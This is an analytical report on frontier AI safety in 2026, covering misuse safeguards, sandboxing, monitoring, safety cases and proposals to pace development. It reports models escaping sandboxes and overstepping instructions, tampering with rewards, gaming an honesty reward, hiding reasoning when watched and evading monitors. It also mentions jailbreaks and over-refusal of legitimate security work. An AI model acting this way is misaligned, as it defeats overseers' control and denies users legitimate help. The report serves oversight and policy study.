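Safeguards against biological misuse matter most if models make a weapon easier to produce. The most direct evidence comes from a randomised trial in the summer of 2025, in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks of the kind needed to make a virus. One group could use AI models and the internet, and the other could use only the internet. The main outcome was whether participants completed the core sequence of tasks, and 5.2 per cent of the AI group did so, compared with 6.6 per cent of the internet-only group. The groups were roughly equal in size, so about four people succeeded in the first and five in the second.

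So few people finished in either group that the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. The AI group also did somewhat better on four of the five tasks, although chance could explain this. The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most novices into competent virologists. But those models are now more than a year old, and the trial did not include trained biologists, who might gain much more from a model because they can already do the practical work.

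The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reported in December 2025 that its experts had found jailbreaks that defeated the safeguards of every system they had tested, across a wide range of harmful requests. But the effort required had risen sharply. For biological misuse, the experts needed about ten minutes to jailbreak one model and more than seven hours to jailbreak another released six months later. That much expert work would deter a casual user but not a well-funded group. The tests predate Fable 5 and Astra, and they measured how long skilled testers took to break the safeguards, not how often criminals break them.

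The companies' threat-intelligence reports describe real offenders. Anthropic's September report covers operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One group, which Anthropic links to Russian state espionage, used Claude at every stage of a campaign against more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Suspected affiliates of the criminal collective ShinyHunters broke into a software provider and took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. In both cases Anthropic intervened after the attackers had taken data, so the models' refusals and classifiers had failed to prevent serious harm.

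All the cases except one involved the weaker Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The exception was a case of illicit distillation, in which someone trains another model on a more capable model's answers. This pattern is consistent with the stricter safeguards on Fable and Mythos working, but it could also reflect their limited availability, since Fable was on sale for only a little over two months of the period and Mythos was never on general sale. The report would also not include a skilled attacker whom Anthropic failed to notice. Anthropic chose the cases because they were unusual, so they don't show how common misuse is or what share of it the company catches. The figure of 832 banned accounts doesn't show this either, because nobody knows how many offenders kept their accounts.

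The report's five biological cases are harder to interpret. Anthropic blocked the accounts because their research could have supported weapons development, but it could not determine whether the work was legitimate. Volz explains in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* that the same kind of research can lead to vaccines. McPhillips reports in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* that the users had evaded the controls that exclude certain regions. This is suspicious, but a scientist in an excluded country might do the same to get help with ordinary work, so it is unclear how many weapons projects, if any, Anthropic prevented.

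### Security researchers

Cybersecurity has the same problem on a much larger scale. Security researchers often write an exploit to prove that a flaw is real, and criminals write one to use the flaw, so their requests to a model may be identical. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders were experiencing high refusal rates across frontier models.

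OpenAI tested how often its models would help with advanced requests, such as combining several exploits or getting past a login system. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 per cent of the requests for ordinary users and 2.0 per cent for members of Daybreak Blue. Blue removes the separate screening of requests, so almost all the blocking must come from refusals trained into the model. OpenAI therefore trained a different version, GPT-5.6-Cyber, which completed 95.0 per cent. The test did not measure how useful the help was.

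There is separate evidence that the help is useful. OpenAI used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find more than 400 flaws in the core of a popular operating system that could each give an attacker higher privileges, as well as a serious flaw in the Chrome browser, which Google has repaired. If the model had refused all such requests, these flaws would have remained for someone else to find.

OpenAI released GPT-5.6-Cyber three days after announcing that Astra might have Critical capability. The Next Web's *OpenAI paused a model over cyber risk on Friday* points out that the Preparedness Framework governs how capable a model is, not who can use it. The release was consistent with the announcement because GPT-5.6-Cyber was below the Critical level, but the model's safety depends heavily on how OpenAI vets customers. OpenAI reviews each application and forbids members from passing on their access or testing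 systems without permission. Only organisations can apply for Daybreak Red, which excludes most independent researchers, including some who find important flaws.

Even careful vetting can fail when the same person does both honest security research and extortion. One ShinyHunters affiliate claimed to have received legitimate rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting flaws to two companies that he or she had also broken into and extorted. A genuine researcher would offer a record of such rewards as evidence when applying for access. Monitoring after approval would be more likely to catch this person, because extortion involves steps that honest research does not.

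### Open-weight models

The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download. As with stolen weights, the developer then has no accounts to refuse, monitor or ban. It can publish a classifier with the model but cannot make anyone use it. The refusals trained into the model remain, but anyone who has the weights can change them. If the developer later discovers a dangerous capability, it can stop offering the download but cannot recall existing copies. Anthropic suspended Fable for every user at once in June, but no government order could do that to a model already on thousands of private computers.

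The Amazon case shows how this weakens restrictions on other models. Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese family of open-weight models, could identify the same flaws as Fable and write the same demonstration, so blocking Fable's answer kept very little from a determined attacker. Restricting access to a model gives substantial protection only while that model is clearly ahead of the open ones, and the main benefit is that defenders have time to repair their systems. Distillation could shorten that time, because a copy trained on a restricted model's answers might itself be released with open weights. This is one reason Fable has a classifier against distillation.

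Open weights also help the defenders discussed above. A researcher whom OpenAI will not approve can still work with an open model, and a hospital that depends on one does not lose it when a government and a company disagree. For models that add little to what attackers already have, these benefits probably outweigh the loss of control over access. The balance is very different for a model at the Critical level. OpenAI limited Astra's exploit functions to approved users and can still withdraw them, but publishing the weights would have given everyone those functions permanently. A developer planning an open release therefore has to finish testing for misuse before it publishes, and needs a wider margin for error than a company that can change its safeguards afterwards.

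## Measures against loss of control

Refusals, classifiers and account bans limit what customers can do with a model, but a company can lose control of a model before any customer uses it. A model in training already runs code and uses tools. Safeguards added just before release give no protection during training, testing or earlier internal use. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers internal use only "in some cases", for risks that arise when a model circumvents oversight.

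Tests designed for release can also miss what a model does over a long task. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that could work alone for very long periods. During limited internal use, it behaved in ways that existing tests had not revealed. In one case, OpenAI told the model to post its results only on Slack, the company's internal messaging service, but the instructions for the public benchmark it was working on called for a submission to GitHub, a site for sharing code. Where earlier models had given up, this one spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then submitted the work publicly. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already copied the technique.

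OpenAI paused access to the model, added safeguards and restored limited access. It published this account on 20 July, the day before it disclosed its part in the Hugging Face intrusion. It reported no serious circumvention of safeguards since access resumed, but that statement covered the model's internal use, not the tests in which other agents had been running.

### Training and testing for alignment

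Alignment training is meant to make a model stay within its task even when nothing prevents it from doing otherwise. Much of the work is removing rewards for cheating, because a model that learns to cheat in one task may behave badly in others.

Anthropic tested this by training a model on 80 real reinforcement learning environments (tasks with their graders) in which earlier models had cheated or reviewers had found that cheating was possible. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that, in simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox and attacked outside systems. It also tampered with its own reward and gave advice on biological weapons to satisfy a grader. The same model before this training and several public Claude models misbehaved less. The comparison is good evidence that heavy cheating in training can cause dangerous behaviour. But the experiment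 used only faulty environments, so it cannot show how much the smaller share of faulty environments in a normal training run contributed to the summer's incidents.

In February, Anthropic discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview after the model began gaming a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. In April, it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10 per cent of them. It also found that some runs had accidentally trained on the chain of thought, which can teach a model to hide its real reasoning. Anthropic now requires environments to follow an agreed specification and pass a new review. Even so, human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. Anthropic suspects that this work prevented worse incidents, but outsiders cannot verify this.

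OpenAI now applies its main alignment techniques, including training models to be honest about what they have done, at more stages of training. It also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long tasks. When it trained a model to remember them, the model stayed aligned for longer.

Before internal use, the developer has to test whether the training worked. OpenAI turns observed failures into new tests, and found that models that improved on these tests also behaved better in practice. A good result may still be misleading if the model recognises that it is being tested. OpenAI therefore recommends that developers measure this recognition and set a level at which they will not proceed, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

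OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it did worse than its predecessor in alignment tests of honesty about its actions and of asking permission before going beyond its task. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi welcomed the decision but expected the same problem to return in later models.

### Isolation, permissions and model weights

Isolation limits the damage when alignment fails. Anthropic admitted that its tests had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the sandbox. It has since moved high-risk cybersecurity tests to stronger sandboxes and used its own models to look for weaknesses in them. A new classifier monitors for escape attempts and unexpected internet access. It blocks such actions before they run, ends the task and alerts a person.

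OpenAI has gone further in one respect by deciding to train frontier models without live internet access. It runs them in sandboxes on virtual machines, cuts the whole computing cluster off from the internet, and has teams of its strongest models continually try to get out. On 20 September, a model nevertheless used a configuration error to gain limited internet access.

Isolation is also impossible when a test needs the internet. In August the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during a test that deliberately gave it internet access. For such tests, Anthropic works with outside testers to check whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that strays from its assigned task.

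Anthropic also asked everyone who tests its unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards to adopt common practices. Testers should check the sandbox before each evaluation and confirm that the task is solvable, because agents tend to look elsewhere when it is not. They should also state limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as facts, such as "You do not have internet access". If someone leaves a connection open by mistake, the instruction still applies, but the statement of fact becomes false and gives the model a reason to treat real systems as part of a simulation. Anthropic made the mistake of stating the limit as a fact in the tests it disclosed in July.

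Limits on permissions reduce what a running agent can reach. Both companies have cut standing privileges, which let an account use a system at any time without requesting access. OpenAI's test of its safeguards for the long-running model shows the benefit. The model entered other machines belonging to its user without good reason, then tried to enter other employees' machines. OpenAI's monitor missed this, but the model failed to get into the other employees' machines.

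The same controls help protect the model weights. Anthropic has reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold the weights, and its computing clusters now block outbound traffic by default. These measures would hinder both an outside thief and a model trying to copy itself. The work began in April and at one stage occupied about 150 product engineers, while product teams stopped developing most new features. It did not cover tests run by other organisations, where the July incidents occurred.

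### Monitoring and incident reporting

OpenAI's monitoring has several stages because investigating every action thoroughly would cost too much. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes the version the company published on 29 October. Small classifiers first look for suspicious patterns in the model's internal activity. An AI reviewer then reads the agent's recent reasoning and tool use. If the reviewer finds something, an investigating agent reconstructs the sequence of events and may call for human help. OpenAI also sends the reviewer a random 5 per cent of the activity that the classifiers did not flag, to find out what they miss.

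The reviewer has to consider the whole sequence of actions because individually acceptable steps can lead to something nobody would have approved. OpenAI learned this from its long-running model, whose safeguards had mostly checked one action at a time.

OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of finding suspicious activity. If the alert is among the most serious, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. An agent could therefore continue for about an hour after the suspicious activity is found. The Chinese news site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* that a system called the Control Room can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of receiving the order.

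Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI's monitoring flagged the September breach within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. That is much better than in June, when nobody noticed the Medicare breach at the time. But it is only one case, and the model's internet access was limited. METR reports that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent three weeks testing OpenAI's monitoring and found several new weaknesses. An earlier METR exercise at Anthropic had a similar result. Since such a short search found new weaknesses, others probably remain.

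Incident reporting starts with internal records that an agent cannot alter. In its guidelines, OpenAI recommends storing agents' transcripts in a form that nobody can edit later. It also recommends investigating causes, escalating more serious incidents and disclosing incidents publicly afterwards. Zvi would count any attempted violation as an incident, even if a safeguard stopped it or the model gave up. This seems right for internal records, because a company that counts only successful escapes learns little about how often its models try to escape.

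### How a safety case works

Each of these measures can fail, so a developer needs a way to judge whether together they are enough for a particular activity. A safety case serves this purpose. Unlike a safety framework, it covers a single activity with a particular model and set of safeguards. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes how the nuclear and aviation industries use safety cases.

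The developer first states the activity and the outcome it must prevent. It then lists the ways that outcome could occur and gives evidence that the safeguards would stop each one. The developer also has to state the assumptions its argument depends on and what discovery would prove them wrong. Reviewers then decide whether to accept the argument.

On 29 September OpenAI published guidelines under which a developer would prepare a safety case before each frontier reinforcement learning run. The safety case would cover alignment training, containment and monitoring, and record dissenting views and remaining risks. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, the research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist would each have a veto. If nobody acknowledged an urgent alert in time, the run would pause automatically. The developer should also be able to trace where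 it had used a misaligned model, for example to generate training data or grade other models.

A much simplified and imaginary case might look like this:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | During a four-week training run, no agent will reach a computer outside the training cluster without staff noticing in time to stop it. |
| Evidence | The company's strongest available model failed to escape during three weeks of trials. Monitors caught 95 of 100 staged escapes. |
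| Assumption | The agents in training will be no better at escaping, or at avoiding notice, than the models in these trials. |
| Finding that would defeat the case | An agent escapes unnoticed, or the model in training proves much better at computer intrusion than the model used in the trials. |

Suppose reviewers estimate a 2 per cent chance that an agent will escape during the run, and the monitors miss 5 per cent of escapes. If the two failures are independent, the chance of an unnoticed escape is 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001, or one in 1,000. But an agent clever enough to escape may also be better at avoiding notice. If such an agent always went unnoticed, the chance would be 2 per cent, 20 times as high. The assumption of independence therefore affects the estimate more than the precision of the test results does.

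If an agent escaped and staff stopped it promptly, as in September, the claim in this example would still hold but the 2 per cent estimate would not, and the company would need to revise the case before continuing. A case that claimed only that no agent would escape would have failed outright.

OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that they are harder to make rigorous for AI than for aviation, because new behaviour can emerge as models become more capable. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that safety cases for frontier AI have departed from established methods of safety assurance and are less effective as a result. Zvi worries that a list of known risks will omit the one that matters, though he thinks the guidelines would be a great improvement if companies fully followed them.

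The September guidelines also cover only reinforcement learning, so they would not require a safety case for the internal use in which OpenAI discovered its long-running model's failures. In November OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and now required stronger evidence of alignment throughout training, but under its guidelines only senior managers at the company can veto a run.

### Risk reports and internal use

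Internal use needs its own assessment because employees may give a model access to things that customers never see, such as the company's source code and infrastructure. If only a release triggered an assessment, a company could rely on an unreleased model for months without assessing it. Anthropic has begun to assess some internal use in its risk reports. Amodei wants the law to require risk assessments for internal use as well as for commercial models.

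Anthropic's first such report, a pilot from the summer of 2025, covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic assessed whether the models might commit sabotage, meaning autonomous misaligned actions that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. It examined nine ways this could happen, such as a model doing deliberately poor safety research, corrupting its successors' training data, or copying itself to another computer and operating there. For each, Anthropic listed the obstacles and estimated how strong they were.

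Three broader claims supported the conclusion that the risk was very low. Opus 4 was unreliable at highly complex tasks, especially those requiring more than tens of minutes of independent work. It could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. It was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across conversations. The evidence included capability tests, an alignment audit and observations of the models in use.

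METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) tested this argument using the full report, an internal review of it and other unpublished material. METR also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that no one had trained the model to remove signs of misalignment from its chain of thought. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible and revised parts of the report.

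METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was very low, but it did not fully accept the argument about hidden reasoning, because a model might follow simple misaligned habits without writing about them. It also thought Anthropic was too confident that the model's ability to recognise tests had not distorted the results. METR could not verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computing power had gone into the models, and it had interviewed only one employee about the company's answers.

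METR's agreement depended partly on Opus 4's limited capabilities, so it offers little reassurance about a model that can work alone for days. METR recommended harder tests that could set an upper limit on what such models can do. Anthropic later committed to similar reports for all models that advance the frontier, as its researcher Sam Bowman explained in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*. METR has since reviewed Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6 and sections of Anthropic's two 2026 risk reports. Under an agreement announced in November, METR will also assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports.

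### The decline in monitorability

Monitorability is how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A model that writes down its intention to cheat is easier to monitor than one that cheats without mentioning it. OpenAI reports that monitorability declined in GPT-6 Astra. This may be part of a wider pattern, as InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) says that OpenAI has found monitoring harder as its models become more capable.

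A model may be less monitorable because it is deceptive or simply because it does more of its work without writing it out. Either explanation weakens a safety case that relies on monitoring. If the monitors in the earlier example missed 30 per cent of escapes instead of 5 per cent, the chance of an unnoticed escape would rise from one in 1,000 to six in 1,000, even if the model were no more likely to escape. A run without alerts would also be weaker evidence that nothing had gone wrong. The developer would have to retest its monitors on the new model and either strengthen the other safeguards or give the model less access.

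OpenAI replies that Astra is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol because of changes that range from the pretraining data to the grading in reinforcement learning. If Astra attempts fewer harmful actions, the monitors have fewer to catch. OpenAI also says it does not depend on any one safeguard.

This is a reasonable defence, but the evidence for better alignment partly depends on monitorability. Testers judge alignment from a model's reasoning and behaviour, so they can be less sure of a good result when the reasoning reveals less. METR had a similar doubt about Opus 4. Classifiers that read the model's internal activity could help, since they do not depend on what it writes. However, OpenAI's most advanced reinforcement learning runs skip this classifier stage, and all their activity goes straight to the AI reviewer. This widens coverage, but the reviewer has to rely on the model's reasoning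 and tool use.

OpenAI now proposes that the criteria for passing the first shared capability limit should centre on monitorability. Under this rule, a decline in monitorability like Astra's could count against moving on to a more capable model even if alignment scores had improved.

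## Pauses, training delays and waiting periods

OpenAI's proposal to make monitorability a condition for moving on to a more capable model would sometimes force a developer to wait. OpenAI and Anthropic each held work back several times in 2026 without such a rule. Amodei has asked the whole industry to slow down, which he calls "pacing the frontier."

Pacing means deliberately slowing capability growth so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development. In Amodei's version, companies continue training models but take enough time to align and safeguard them, and outside evaluators confirm that they have done so. A pause is a temporary stop to a particular activity, such as a training run. A moratorium is a halt across many developers, by agreement or law. In a delayed release, a company finishes a model but waits to sell it.

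Delaying a release does little by itself to slow AI development, because the company's researchers can use the unreleased model to build the next one. Postponing a training run does slow development, unless the company later makes up the time. Anthropic relies on this distinction when critics point out that it kept launching products after calling for a slowdown. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of the company's announcements, quotes Anthropic product manager Dianne Penn as saying, "We called for pacing, not pausing." Her distinction is sound, although revenue from those products helps pay for the next model.

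### From a moratorium to a speed limit

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. No leading developer did so. Later that year *Coordinated Pausing*, by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, proposed that a developer pause some of its work whenever one of its models failed a test for dangerous capabilities. It would notify other developers, which would pause related work too. They would resume once they had adequate safeguards. The scheme depends on rivals pausing together, which competition law may forbid.

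Anthropic returned to the idea of a joint halt in June 2026. Its *When AI builds itself* warns that people could lose control of AI systems capable of recursive self-improvement, or building their own successors. Fortune (2026) reported that the company favoured a pause only if several well-resourced developers in several countries stopped under the same conditions. According to Scientific American, the developers would also need a credible way to show that they had slowed. The magazine quotes the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, who doubted that the call was genuine.

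In July, 1,386 of the companies' employees made a more modest request in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow automated AI research deliberately, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They argued that society might need the option to gain time, and that every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories included company leaders, among them Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

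By 12 September Amodei thought that the slowdown itself had to begin. He gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build the next generation of AI, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a misaligned swarm of agents might do. His plan has three steps:

1. Every frontier developer gives embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors working inside the company, access close to an employee's.
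2. Frontier developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in their way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the evaluators immediately. Il Foglio's *The vices and virtues of the AI giants* (2026) considers this promise credible because the company has to spend money and give up confidentiality to keep it, whereas the limits on progress would also apply to its competitors.

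The plan for global coordination has four levels, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*. Amodei thought a global pause was unlikely. According to TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*, he also wanted democracies to keep as large a lead as possible over autocracies so that they would have room to slow down.

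Altman and Musk endorsed the essay the day it appeared, according to Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026), and Altman promised to admit evaluators too. None of the endorsements specified a maximum rate of progress for a company. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown and that the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called the plan an attempt to hold back China's AI. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that a commercial race makes harm more likely but did not think the company winning that race should set its speed.

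### What the companies held back

Anthropic had delayed a release for safety reasons well before anyone spoke of pacing. In February 2025 its safety staff feared that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then close to release, could help people make biological weapons. Amodei ordered more tests despite strong commercial pressure. After almost a week the team concluded that the model was less capable than it had feared, as Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025) recounts from Bloomberg's reporting. That delay was short because a test could settle the question. The delays of 2026 lasted longer, and most of them gave the company time to repair something:

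| Measure | Trigger | Scope | Length and status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic holds back Mythos, February to June | The model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws | General release; selected organisations had access | About four months; over |
| OpenAI pauses training, August | The July intrusion and Astra's possible Critical capability | Reinforcement learning for models due for deployment, and the largest planned run | Two weeks for models due for deployment; until 28 August for the largest run; over |
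| Anthropic pauses training environments, summer | Probably the intrusions during its tests | Higher-risk reinforcement learning environments; cybersecurity tests by outside firms | Several weeks for the environments |
| OpenAI pauses work on its most capable models, September | Agents that evaded internet restrictions or probed government sites | Training, testing and other use of the models with tools | No fixed end; some work had probably resumed by late November |
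| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, 28 September | Poor results in alignment tests | One planned release | No new date for that version; GPT-6.2 Astra followed |
| Anthropic postpones pretraining, November | No incident; the company wanted better security and alignment | The next frontier model; smaller-scale research continues | At least six weeks, to January; still running in early December |
| Anthropic pauses general releases, autumn | Misuse classifiers below the company's standard | New frontier models | Until the classifiers improve |

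OpenAI's August decision took training time away from its most important models. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, calls the decision admirable but doubts that it settled the question of safety. She reports that Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The pause gave OpenAI time to improve security, but OpenAI released the model even though the testers had said they could not tell whether it was safe.

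Press accounts differ on what prompted the September pause. The Press Trust of India attributed it to the agent that got past internet restrictions on 20 September (*OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026), while the Associated Press linked it to incidents during the summer (*OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...*, 2026). OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident that it had additional safeguards in place, which left the decision to the company. By the end of November it was offering GPT-6.2 Astra and had arranged for METR to assess its largest reinforcement learning run, so at least some training had probably resumed.

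OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra rather than offer it to customers. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* attributes the decision to concerns that OpenAI's own researchers raised. The decision slowed OpenAI only modestly, since a successor replaced the model within about two months.

Anthropic's postponement of pretraining comes closest to what Amodei means by pacing, because it takes place before the new model exists. Amodei says no incident prompted it, but the company had already had a year of warnings, including the intrusions by its own models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) reports that dozens of engineers moved from improving capability to security, alignment and monitoring, and that more than 100 other employees were to follow. Anthropic now trains its most sensitive models on isolated computing clusters.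 Reuters reports that the company found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei will extend the delay if he is not satisfied with the progress by January.

He announced the delay on 30 November. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the critical personal blog Tech Trenches, points out that Anthropic had already told investors in its 26 October prospectus about a delay of "more than a month" to protect the model weights. The prospectus listed the delay as a business risk and the essay presented it as an example for other companies, descriptions that can both be true.

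Anthropic has also delayed the full internal deployment of a frontier model, which Reuters mentions only briefly. This may affect the pace of development more than a delayed launch does, because it limits how much the company's own researchers can use the model.

### How a waiting period works

A waiting period, which bars a developer from using a new model to improve future models for a fixed time after training, makes that kind of restraint a rule. Amodei accepts that AI cannot yet build its own successor without people, but he thinks it may be able to soon, and he wants the rule in place before then.

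Anthropic has a 14-day waiting period for research aimed at making later models more capable, which applies after it trains each model that "advances the frontier", according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Safety, security and alignment work is exempt, so researchers can study the model from the first day and use it to improve safeguards. CEO Dario Amodei calls the rule an experiment and may lengthen the wait. He wants Congress to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days, with a qualified agency able to extend that period.

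He compares the wait to a control rod, which keeps the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor from running away. Without a wait, a new model can immediately start work on its successor, which then arrives sooner and does the same for the model after it. The wait gives people some time to examine each model before it influences the next.

A waiting period also limits how many generations of models a year can each help build the next. If every model must wait 90 days before helping to build another, the limit is about four generations a year (365 ÷ 90 ≈ 4), even if training took no time. A 14-day wait allows 26. No developer produces frontier models nearly that fast, so Anthropic's rule would limit the number of generations only if progress became far faster than it is now.

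The effect at today's speeds depends on how often new models arrive. Suppose a developer finishes one every 120 days. A 14-day wait then removes about 12 per cent of the time for which each model could do research before its successor arrives (14 ÷ 120), and a 90-day wait removes 75 per cent. The loss of research is smaller than the loss of time, because the researchers can still use the previous model. If the new model would make them 1.5 times as productive as the old one does, the figures are:

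| Wait | Days of research use left out of 120 | Time lost | Research output lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 106 | 12% | 4% |
| 60 days | 60 | 50% | 17% |
| 90 days | 30 | 75% | 25% |

With the 90-day wait, the developer works 90 days at the old rate and 30 days at 1.5 times that rate, which equals 135 days of work at the old rate. Without the wait, it would have done the equivalent of 180 days.

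These calculations leave out several factors. If computing power limits research more than the quality of AI assistance does, the wait slows research less. But delaying one model also delays every model it would have helped to build, so the losses can accumulate. The interval between models may also change. If models arrived every 60 days, a 14-day wait would take up 23 per cent of the interval, and a 90-day wait would outlast it, so a newer model would exist before the company could use the older one in research. A developer could also weaken the rule by using an unfinished version of the model before training officially ends.

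Anthropic's 14-day waiting period also leaves little time for study. The METR and Redwood employees who tested OpenAI's monitoring needed three weeks, so a similar exercise would not fit into that period, though it would fit easily into 60 days.

The exemption for safety work is hard to apply. Suppose a new model rewrites the software that schedules training jobs, and the change both closes a security hole and makes training 10 per cent faster. Anthropic could reasonably call this security work, even though it also benefits the next model. Tech Trenches objects that the company decides for itself which work is exempt, and has not said that anyone will verify the 14-day period or publish a log of the jobs that used the model. Amodei suggests that an evaluator could judge which work is exempt. The rule needs a check of this kind, because the staff who want to use the new model should not be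 the only ones to classify what they do with it.

### Four premises behind the argument

The case for pacing, as Amodei and the employees make it, rests on four premises:

- Capability is growing faster than the ability to make it safe.
- Developers would turn extra time into greater safety.
- Rivals would not simply overtake a company that slowed down.
- Other people could verify that it had slowed down.

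The best evidence that capability is accelerating comes from METR, whose researchers worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October. They found that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* quotes METR's guess that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative before publication, so outsiders cannot verify much of this.

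In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam accepts that AI is helping to improve AI but calculates that the feedback would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Each advance in AI research tends to take more resources than the last, which works against runaway improvement. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, an OpenAI employee's personal view, reports another doubt about METR's result, which is that spending on computing power has grown even faster than capability. The writer supports laws to keep people in control of AI development but fears that broad limits would treat all use of AI in AI research as dangerous.

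These are good reasons to doubt an imminent explosion of capability, but they weaken the argument for pacing less. That argument requires only that safety work is falling behind, which steady rapid progress could cause, and Naam himself expects progress to be extremely fast by the standards of other technologies. The argument is weaker on whether safeguards are in fact falling behind. METR measured how fast capability improves, but nobody has a similar measure for safeguards, so the claim rests mainly on the year's incidents and the decline in monitorability. Il Foglio argues that most of the incidents call for ordinary remedies, such as properly configured sandboxes and full liability for negligent releases, and asks why a global agreement on speed is necessary. Better sandboxes would have prevented several of the breaches, but developers could not use them to determine whether a model that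 behaves well in tests will continue to do so.

Amodei once doubted that extra time would make AI safer. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so researchers could learn little about alignment from them. Current models do show the behaviour that worries researchers, so researchers can now study it, and he believes an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk. AI may also speed up the safety work. According to Noahpinion, Anthropic's models achieved a 97 per cent improvement in performance in one project on an open problem in AI safety, against 23 per cent for two human researchers with a similar amount of time. This result favours a waiting period with an exemption for safety work, although a single project with a measurable score is weak evidence about problems that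 nobody knows how to score.

A company can spend the weeks of a delay on capability research. UA.News reports that Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues during the delay, and that Amodei admits this will make up for some of the lost time. If it recovered two of the six weeks, the real slowdown would be four. Amodei says it cannot recover all six, and the transfer of engineers supports him, because people who are fixing security problems are not designing the next model. But the count of 18,000 repairs measures effort, not how much harder the weights have become to steal, and it has no bearing on whether the next model will be aligned.

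Some people who agree that more time is needed think six weeks is far too little. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano considers an AI takeover possible within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause until alignment and security are in a much better state. On that forecast, Anthropic's delay covers between 12 and 23 per cent of the time remaining. Under Christiano's proposal, work would resume when developers met a standard rather than after a fixed period. Amodei has partly moved towards this by promising to extend the delay if necessary, but he has not published the standard.

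Competition is the objection companies raise most often. According to Amodei, US frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and their models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A six-week delay would use up almost half of a three-month lead. Amodei believes that Anthropic gave up much of a several-month lead by holding back Mythos. Rodriguez points out that OpenAI's framework allows the company to relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

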